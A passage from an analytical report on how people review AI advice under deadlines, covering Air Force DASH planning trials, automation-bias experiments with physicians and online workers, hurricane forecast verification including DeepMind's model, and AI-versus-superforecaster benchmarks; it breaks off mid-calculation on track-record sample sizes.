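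Weather, the source of General Claude's example, played a limited part in DASH-3. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* calls it a key focus, but Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary one. The simulation could not fully include effects such as airfield closures, so organisers introduced them by hand. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake seen in DASH-2.

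The Air Force, which hopes to field such tools, wrote the problems, ran the trial and judged the answers. Outside judges who didn't know which plans came from software would have made the result more convincing. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

### Results from 2026

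The Air Force has published less about the quality of the plans in its 2026 trials. In May, it linked three tools in sequence. The first identified what could be done about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third worked out full courses of action. An Air Force captain said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week's practice. In July, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that the data was still being analyzed and only initial trends were available.

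Chaining AI tools together makes their plans harder to review. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, only 73% of the plans are free of error. A reviewer who sees only the final plan may miss a mistake that the first tool made and the others built on.

Another DASH trial took place in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that showed companies and operators in real time how each run was going, but gives no figures for speed or validity.

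### Review capacity as a limit

*Execution and Evaluation* offers a simple formula for how much output people can check. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) lets G be the number of outputs, κ the human time that each one needs, V the human time available and m the share of checking that software can do at any volume. The share of outputs that can be checked is then

min{1, m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)}.

Suppose five reviewers have an hour to check 6,000 plans, and each plan takes one reviewer a minute. They can check 300, or 5%. If software can do 80% of the checking, for instance by rejecting every infrared weapon proposed for a cloudy target, the share checked rises to 81%. The formula doesn't estimate how many errors remain in the unchecked plans.

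Nobody needs to read all 6,000 plans. Twenty problems in an hour leaves three minutes for each, enough to glance at the top three options. But the software has already discarded the other 297 of the 300 options for each problem, and if it ignores cloud, the top three may all share the same flaw. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human "on the loop" makes some final decisions after the computer has recommended, prioritised and sequenced the options. That person therefore has little influence over which options they can choose from.

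Something similar happened at a software company when management told engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that the number of proposed code changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on as many changes as before but approved about twice as many without comment.

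This did the company no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. Automated review had also spread from about 19% of changes to 84%, which may have helped. Battle managers have less room for error because they cannot undo a missile strike the way a company can undo a bad code change.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, and that the remedy is to limit what enters review. A headquarters could easily do this by asking for three plans instead of 300, but it might then miss options that people overlook, which are part of the tools' value. In DASH-2, for example, one battle manager realised that a space-based sensor might do a job for which he would automatically have sent a reconnaissance aircraft into danger. It would be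 better to let the tool generate hundreds of plans, have separate software reject those that break fixed rules, and show people a few that take fundamentally different approaches.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle network programmes, prefers to keep uses of AI narrow. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators will then still have a good sense of what the results should look like and can check them. This is sensible for routine work. But people's own plans failed about half the time on the problems in DASH-3, so their sense of a good result was probably unreliable where the tool was most useful.

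### What a weak reviewer adds

A commander could respond by refusing any AI plan that the staff have not thoroughly reviewed, and using the staff's own plans when time runs out. If the DASH-3 figures held, this would be underreliance on AI and would lead to many more invalid plans. Out of 100 problems, the staff would produce invalid plans for 52, compared with 3 for the best tool.

The benefit of a quick review depends on the reviewer and the tool. The Air Force has not said how many bad plans its operators caught, so suppose that a hurried reviewer passes 95% of valid plans and catches half of the invalid ones. If 97% of a tool's plans are valid, 92.15% of all its plans are valid and pass, and 1.5% are invalid and pass. Valid plans therefore make up 92.15/93.65, or 98.4%, of those that pass. The table repeats the calculation for a tool whose plans are valid 70% of the time, like the one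 in DASH-2 before its adjustment, and for the plans people made in DASH-3.

| Valid before review | Valid among plans that pass | Plans rejected | Valid plans among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 98.4% | 6% | 76% |
| 70% | 81.6% | 19% | 19% |
| 48% | 63.7% | 28% | 8% |

With the best tool, the reviewer adds little, and three quarters of the plans they reject are valid. The same reviewer is far more useful with the 70% tool, but nearly one in five of the plans that pass is still invalid. Raising that tool's validity from 70% to 90% would help more than this reviewer does, even if nobody reviewed the plans.

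### When only one plan is on offer

Mistakenly rejecting a valid plan does little harm when the tool has produced ten plans, because the commander can take another. When the tool has produced only one, rejecting it leaves the commander without a plan. Out of 1,000 single plans from the 97% tool, the reviewer rejects 15 invalid ones and about 49 valid ones. If nothing replaces them, the review is worthwhile only if acting on an invalid plan does at least 3.2 times as much harm as acting on a valid one does good. The harm could easily be that great for a strike that might kill civilians, but it might not be for rerouting aircraft to another base.

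Staff would usually write a replacement. If 48% of their replacements are valid, review lowers the number of valid plans per 1,000 from 970 to 952, and each replacement takes another 19 minutes. With the 70% tool, review and replacement raise the number from 700 to about 754. The number stays the same when the tool is right about 90% of the time.

Asking the tool for another plan would work better. If 97% of its plans are valid, replacing each rejected plan with a new one yields about 983 valid plans in 1,000, even if nobody reviews the replacements. This assumes that the new plan doesn't repeat the old mistake, so the reviewer should tell the tool what was wrong and ask for a different approach.

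People reviewing plans from a very good tool also need practice recognising valid plans that look odd. For every 1,000 plans, cutting mistaken rejections from 5% to 1% would save about 39 valid ones, while catching every invalid plan would stop only 15 more. Those 15 may still matter more where an invalid plan could be catastrophic.

### Plans and strategic assessments

A course of action is relatively easy to judge because many of its requirements are written down. A reviewer can check whether the aircraft has enough fuel, whether the weapon works against the target and whether the tanker arrives in time. The reviewer can reject a plan that fails any one of these checks, even without being able to devise a better one. Software can do many of the checks too. But the list of requirements may be incomplete, as in the case of the infrared weapon, and the facts behind a plan may be wrong, as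 they were at Minab.

Reviewers have far less to check a strategic assessment against. If an AI system predicts that a blockade will end within a month because the other side fears a wider war, they can't verify that with a table of fuel loads, because the outcome depends on what foreign leaders intend and how they respond to decisions not yet made. Reviewers can check the facts cited, but the conclusion may be wrong even if every fact is right. The 97% from DASH-3 therefore doesn't show how often such an assessment would be correct.

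Ohlund told Henley that future Air Force trials will include ambiguous problems where people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Two competent judges could then disagree about whether a plan is valid, so the Air Force would need to report how often its judges agree as well as how many plans they approve.

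## Experiments on how people use AI advice under time pressure

In experiments smaller than the Air Force trials, researchers have measured how often people catch bad AI advice. Three of these experiments compared people working with and without a deadline.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked paid online participants to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for working out the best medicine. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the advice along with the puzzle, while others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Those under time pressure had a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could still answer after it ran out. The researchers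 defined overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant's answer matched.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, recruited 28 pathology experts, just over half of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates beside the images. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The measure of reliance was

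|final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|),

where the three terms are the expert's final estimate, the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. An expert who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% scores 0.5.

The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the deadline had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

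| Experiment and measure | No deadline | Deadline | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment (159 people): overreliance, advice shown first | 51% | 56% | No (p = 0.13) |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment (316 people): overreliance, advice shown first | 41% | 59% | Yes (p = 0.008) |
| The same experiment: overreliance, own answer first | 36% | 44% | Described only as marginal |
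| Rosbach and colleagues: reliance on AI | 0.49 | 0.55 | Yes (p = 0.005, one-tailed) |
| Rosbach and colleagues: confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 3.63 | Not tested |

Swaroop and colleagues think they missed the effect in their first experiment because the same people alternated between timed and untimed puzzles. People who had worked under a time limit kept working fast after it was gone. In the second experiment, each person worked under only one condition, and the rise was clear. The explanation is plausible, and it suggests that staff may keep rushing for a while after a deadline has passed.

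The pathologists' extra reliance is small, and part of it may be an artefact of the measure, which ignores whether an expert moved towards the advice or away from it. An expert who moves from 40% to 30% after seeing advice of 60% still scores 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which would raise the score even if the AI had no more influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data with a model that accounts for direction. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. They did not test that change directly, but it is consistent with greater reliance on the AI. They also repeated the reliance test in its stricter two-tailed form, which counts a fall as well as a rise, and the difference remained statistically significant (p = 0.017).

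The confidence scores matter because a supervisor might ask hurried staff how sure they are. These pathologists would have given almost the same answer with or without the countdown, even though they relied more on the AI when the clock was running.

In the third experiment of *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People can do this barely better than chance, and the AI's advice was deliberately wrong on half the reviews. Everyone answered before seeing the advice. In the timed condition, a right answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. The workers rushed, taking about 20 seconds on average, and generally became worse at accepting right advice and at rejecting wrong advice. Both declines were statistically reliable only in the group whose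 advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT (p = 0.028 and p = 0.009, corrected for multiple tests). The experiment's accuracy figures are unsafe to use because the paper's table gives identical numbers for all three groups, but according to its text, the group with ChatGPT's explanations was reliably more accurate than the other two.

Deadlines also make people perform worse when they have no AI. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, time pressure lowered the average score of participants without advice from 0.66 to 0.51. When participants saw the advice first, the average fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. So although the deadline made people follow more bad advice, it also made the AI more useful to them. An office that tries to avoid overreliance by turning off its AI system under a deadline could easily make more errors.

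### Counting the two errors separately

Haduong and Smith measured reliance with two rates, because a single figure cannot show whether people relied on the right advice. Both rates require a record of each person's answer before the advice arrives. The first is how often people switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and a low rate means underreliance. The second is how often people kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong, and a low rate means overreliance.

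*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the same two rates in 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer of a language model that had searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians accepted right advice in 110 of the 171 cases where they needed it (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

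Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the model gave them far more chances to gain than to lose. Each chance to gain added 0.643 right answers on average, and each chance to lose removed 0.354. With a worse model, the same habits would lower accuracy once chances to lose were more than 1.8 times as common as chances to gain. A manager who sees staff performing better with AI advice therefore can't conclude that they are good at judging it.

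In their reanalysis, Rosbach and colleagues put automation bias at 7%, based on 38 of 560 estimates in which a pathologist gave up a right answer after wrong advice. But the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher than 7% among cases where the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. Pathologists gave up right answers this way in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The resulting errors averaged 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but there were too few cases for a reliable test.

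In that analysis, an answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the level a sample needs for one kind of DNA sequencing. By this standard, the experts changed 38 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 29 wrong answers after right advice, even though the AI reduced the average size of their errors. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people sometimes change their minds when they look at an image again after two weeks. But an official deciding whether to order a recall also faces a threshold, and AI advice that improves the average estimate may still push some decisions to the wrong side of it.

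### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Some researchers insert errors into AI advice because the system may make too few mistakes on its own to study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

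Physicians offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was probably about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

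The trial shows that physicians with this kind of training can still be misled by flawed AI advice. It can't show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none, because every physician had both the training and access to AI advice. Both groups had the same 75 minutes, so the 14-point difference measures the effect of flawed advice, not of the deadline.

*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an earlier experiment with mammograms that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

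*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports far milder results. In that trial, eight pathologists made 5,264 readings with help from an AI system that was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists replaced their own right answer with a wrong AI answer in 12 readings, while 477 readings went from wrong to right. Planted errors may mislead people more than natural ones, which can occur in cases that people also get wrong or where the mistake is obvious. People also have few errors to follow when the system is rarely wrong, so the result reflects the system's accuracy as well as the pathologists' vigilance.

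Physicians in ordinary practice may be more independent too. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which physicians who had help from a chatbot wrote notes indistinguishable from those of physicians who had none. This is good evidence that the assisted physicians weren't copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but weak evidence that they would have caught an error, because the researchers planted none.

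Shaw and Nave ran experiments in which people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. One experiment had 485 participants, half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Accurate advice made up for the accuracy lost to the time limit, while faulty advice lowered accuracy with or without the limit. In another experiment, offering money and feedback did not eliminate this harm. Across all the experiments, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

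Together with the physicians' trial, this suggests that a longer deadline alone would not remove most overreliance. People often follow wrong advice even when they aren't rushed, so extra time will help mainly if staff use it to examine information other than the advice.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. It reduced the damage in the mammogram experiment, and more experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimates less weight. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast imaging, more training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though that figure is very uncertain because the study had only 20 residents. But experts who give all AI advice less weight will also miss more of the good advice.

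AI advice may also make people less willing to wait. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another. With access to an AI system, participants almost never declined, although they still could. The effect persisted when accuracy earned money. The minister in the heparin case might do best to hold shipments until the laboratory results arrive, which is a way of declining to answer for now. If an AI analysis has already identified a culprit, waiting may feel less natural.

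### What answering first costs

The best-studied way to slow people's acceptance of AI advice is to make them record their own answer before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to a language model's suggestion when they saw it first.

In the alien puzzles under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% for those who saw the advice at once (p = 0.04). They also took about a third longer per puzzle, 55 seconds instead of 41 (p = 0.02). The two groups' average scores, 0.76 and 0.74, were statistically indistinguishable. Answering first may also make people ignore some good advice, because experts who have already done the work can pay less attention to what comes after it.

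At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, and someone who answers first would finish about 22. For an office with a pile of routine reports, answering first would mean a large loss of output with no clear gain in accuracy. It may still be worth the extra time for a single report that could lead to a boarding or an airstrike, since following wrong advice there could do far more harm than rejecting good advice.

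A headquarters might also be able to apply the rule only to the people who need it. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised the first group's accuracy from 55% to 70% but only slowed the second group down. People's tendency to overrely was fairly stable between the two halves of a session, but personality questionnaires predicted it poorly. A headquarters could therefore learn more from watching how its staff handle planted errors in an exercise than from giving them a questionnaire. The comparison was exploratory, so it needs replication before a headquarters bases a rule on it.

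Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not fully protect people from wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, but the physicians still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI's wrong advice contradicted. The order may also matter less when the AI is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnoses over conventional resources whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

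Other methods aim to make people think longer. Some designers delay the advice or show it only on request. Haduong and Smith deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. Their participants spent 40% longer on the first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but overall performance changed little. The extra thought seems to have been of little use because participants had no good way to tell a fake review from a real one.

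The time left for reconsidering also matters. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, and usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise. A staff that spends most of an afternoon on its own answer could likewise keep it because nobody has time to take the AI's seriously. Answering first, though meant as a safeguard, would then cause underreliance.

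A government can avoid some of this delay by working in parallel. While the AI system processes the hospital records, the minister's epidemiologist could write down the most likely cause of the deaths and what evidence would change that view. This takes no extra time, and it leaves a record of whether the advice changed anyone's mind. It works only if the epidemiologist can form a useful view without the analysis, which battle managers often could not do on the unfamiliar problems in DASH-3.

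### From one person at a screen to a government

These experiments tested medical staff and online workers, so officials, military officers or intelligence analysts might behave differently. The tasks also took only seconds or minutes. Most participants could do little with extra time except think again, whereas a minister with six hours can have a laboratory test the drug. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how readily people defer to AI advice than of how well an organisation can check it.

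A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of a busy day. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, and crisis staff also have other reports to read. The written cases in most medical trials are fixed, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* observes, while in a crisis new information keeps arriving. That information could help staff correct an early mistake, or they could interpret it in light of the AI's first answer.

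Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. Someone deciding whether to board a ship will presumably take more care than someone trying to win 50 cents, but may be tired and frightened too. Participants also have plenty of opportunity to become suspicious when their adviser is wrong a third or half of the time. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. If so, the experiments may understate how often people would miss a rare mistake by a system that had been right for months.

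Researchers can measure overreliance only because they already know the right answers. A leader often learns the truth late or never, particularly if acting on the advice changes what happens. Few government offices could therefore calculate rates like the physicians' 64% or so for their own staff from real crises, though they could from exercises.

Leaders also have staffs, and it is hard to say whether that makes overreliance better or worse. A colleague with different information may spot the error. But if an aide accepts a wrong analysis and passes on only its conclusion, the leader is less likely to catch the error than someone who saw the original. The experiments probably apply better to aides than to leaders. The false report on the Chinese ship, for example, began with one analyst querying a chatbot, and that analyst's situation was close to that of a physician reading a language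 model's diagnosis.

Governments could study the rest of the chain by giving the same exercise to several crisis staffs, planting an error in the AI analysis for half of them and shortening the deadline for half of each group. Observers would record who found the error, what they checked the analysis against and whether the warning reached the person in charge. The study should also include exercises in which the analysis is surprising but right, because otherwise a staff that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

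## Scored track records in hurricane forecasting and in forecasts of world events

Unlike most leaders in a crisis, hurricane forecasters find out within five days whether a forecast was right. The US National Hurricane Center has scored its own forecasts for decades, and its scores for 2025 include an AI model from Google DeepMind. Few fields have as good a record comparing an AI system with human experts on the same urgent questions.

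### How the centre scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the centre forecasts the storm's position and wind speed at eight times over the next five days. To score the forecasts, analysts reconstruct each storm's actual path and strength after the season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual wind speeds.

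Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the centre also compares each forecast with a baseline. This comes from a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. A forecast's skill is

100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

For two-day forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, the average error was 191 nautical miles for the baseline, 49.2 for the centre and 41.4 for DeepMind's model. The centre's skill was therefore 74% and the model's was 78%. In the eastern Pacific, the centre broke its own accuracy records at most lead times that year. But the baseline's errors there were also mostly 5% to 15% smaller than usual, so the storms were probably somewhat easier to forecast.

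The report compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, because otherwise a model could score better just by having no forecasts for the hardest storms. DeepMind's model became available after the season had begun, so comparisons with it leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

The centre also uses its record to show the public how far off a forecast may be. The cone on a hurricane map is made up of circles around the forecast positions, each large enough to contain two thirds of the centre's errors over the previous five years. In 2026 the three-day circle for the Atlantic had a radius of 95 nautical miles. A mayor who knows no meteorology can see from the cone whether the town is within the usual range of error.

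The centre gives some forecasts as probabilities and can check their calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In 2025 it issued 664 Atlantic forecasts of the chance that an area of bad weather would become a tropical cyclone. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated. When the centre put the seven-day chance at 10% to 30%, cyclones formed more often than it had forecast.

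### DeepMind's model over two seasons

The table gives the average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles, with the number of forecasts behind each comparison.

| Lead time | Atlantic: centre | Atlantic: DeepMind | Forecasts | Eastern Pacific: centre | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
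| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the centre's for the first three days, but it had no advantage by the fifth. In the eastern Pacific, the two did equally well at one day, and the model did 27% better at four. Trusting the model only at short range, as the Atlantic results suggest, would therefore have been a mistake in the Pacific. Chance may explain part of the difference, since each column covers only one season's storms.

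The model's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the centre's in the Atlantic and less accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. Its three-day wind forecasts there were off by 12.9 knots on average, compared with 10.5 for the centre's.

The model's track forecasts were even better in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, for storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the centre's at five days, and its intensity errors were about the same. Its track forecasts were still ahead in mid-October. These figures are preliminary, and the centre's report may not appear for months, since the 2025 report came out at the end of March.

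The DeepMind model's most visible success was its forecast of Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida on 9 October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main conventional systems were at least a day late.

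Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the success is a single case. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett, then the centre's science officer, said that forecasters don't like to judge a new tool by one success or failure, and that the official forecast was more accurate than any individual model over many storms. The 2025 figures no longer support the second claim for track forecasts.

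The centre's forecasters could consult DeepMind's model while preparing their own forecasts, so in hindsight they gave it too little weight when predicting storm tracks. This underreliance was hard to avoid in the model's first season, when nobody knew how well it would do and AI models didn't always deliver their output on time. After a second season with the same result, forecasters have much better grounds for relying on it.

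### Three hours to weigh the models

The centre publishes each forecast three hours after the forecast's start time. The main US global model takes about four hours to run, so its latest run always arrives too late. Forecasters instead take the previous run and shift it to match the storm's current position and strength. The verification report scores the version of each model that was available before the deadline, because forecasters could not have used a later one. An office that tests an AI system with a whole day and complete records may learn little about how well the system would answer within a few hours.

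In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, who runs the centre's operations division, said individual models can "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections from cycle to cycle". Specialists therefore decide which models best capture the storm and blend them. They also examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure, which he said an algorithm does not do.

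A tool called HCCA does some of the weighing automatically. It combines several models, using weights calculated in advance from their past performance, and tries to correct their known biases. Forecasters therefore don't have to argue about those weights in the three hours they have. According to Lowry, HCCA was the best guide to intensity in 2026, ahead of DeepMind's model, which the centre added to some of its combined forecasts that year.

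A blend of forecasts can be more accurate than the best forecast in it. If two unbiased forecasts err independently, each should get a weight proportional to 1 divided by the square of its typical error. At three days in the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's model missed by 66.5 nautical miles and the European centre's conventional model by 102.7. Under this rule, DeepMind's model would get about 70% of the weight, and the blend would miss by about 56 nautical miles. The real gain would be smaller because the errors are not fully independent. Brown notes that the AI models learned from a baseline built by physics-based models.

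Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast shifts between updates, which matters to the people who use it. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors overall than the centre. But the model's forecast jumped around erratically at first, while the centre moved its forecast steadily east. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that Franklin thought the centre had settled on the right track sooner. The centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials can't keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation as the forecast shifts.

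### Scoring forecasts of world events

Many forecasts of political and economic events give a probability that something will happen, such as two countries signing a ceasefire by 1 March. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives the ceasefire an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the countries sign and 0.8² = 0.64 if they don't.

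Suppose that four forecasters each answer the same five questions, giving the same probability every time, and that four of the five events happen.

| Probability given | Score on each event that happened | Score on the one that didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A simple count would say that the first three forecasters did equally well, with four right out of five. The Brier score favours the one who said 80%, which is how often the events happened. More generally, if an event's true chance is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

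q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is uncertainty that nobody can remove, and the second is the penalty for being wrong about the chance. Forecasters therefore do best by giving their honest estimate. That makes the score useful to the minister in the heparin case, whose decision depends on whether events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time.

### AI systems and expert forecasters in 2026

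The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses two kinds of questions. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. "Dataset" questions, such as whether a share price will rise, are generated automatically from databases.

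The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that the superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points. By the formula above, a forecaster would lose roughly that much by being 13 percentage points off the true chance on every question. The institute expected AI systems to close the gap around November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

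They were slightly early. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI (p = 0.15 and p = 0.16) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary table for dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

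The comparison has limited evidence about the superforecasters. They last took part in 2024, and their score comes from 521 dataset questions and only 57 market questions, although the two kinds count equally. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). It adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time limits, while AI developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect.

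One superforecaster argued in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that, with several systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are fair. They are much weaker against the tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, where AI systems and people answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, competed on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots based on their results on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 could not earn a bot a place. On a scale where zero means the two teams did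 equally well, the bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03 on 93 questions.

The gap narrowed again that summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the bot team, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

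The two tests have different weaknesses, but their results agree, so the best AI systems are now about as good as expert forecasters on questions of this kind. This is not true of AI systems in general, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. An official therefore needs the track record of the particular system in use. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones.

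### How many cases a record needs

A track record can easily be too short to distinguish a good adviser from a mediocre one. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

Suppose a ministry knows that its usual adviser is right 80% of the time and wants to find out whether a new AI system is right 90% of the time. If the system were no better than the adviser, its hit rate over n independent cases would have a standard error of

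√(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.4/√n.

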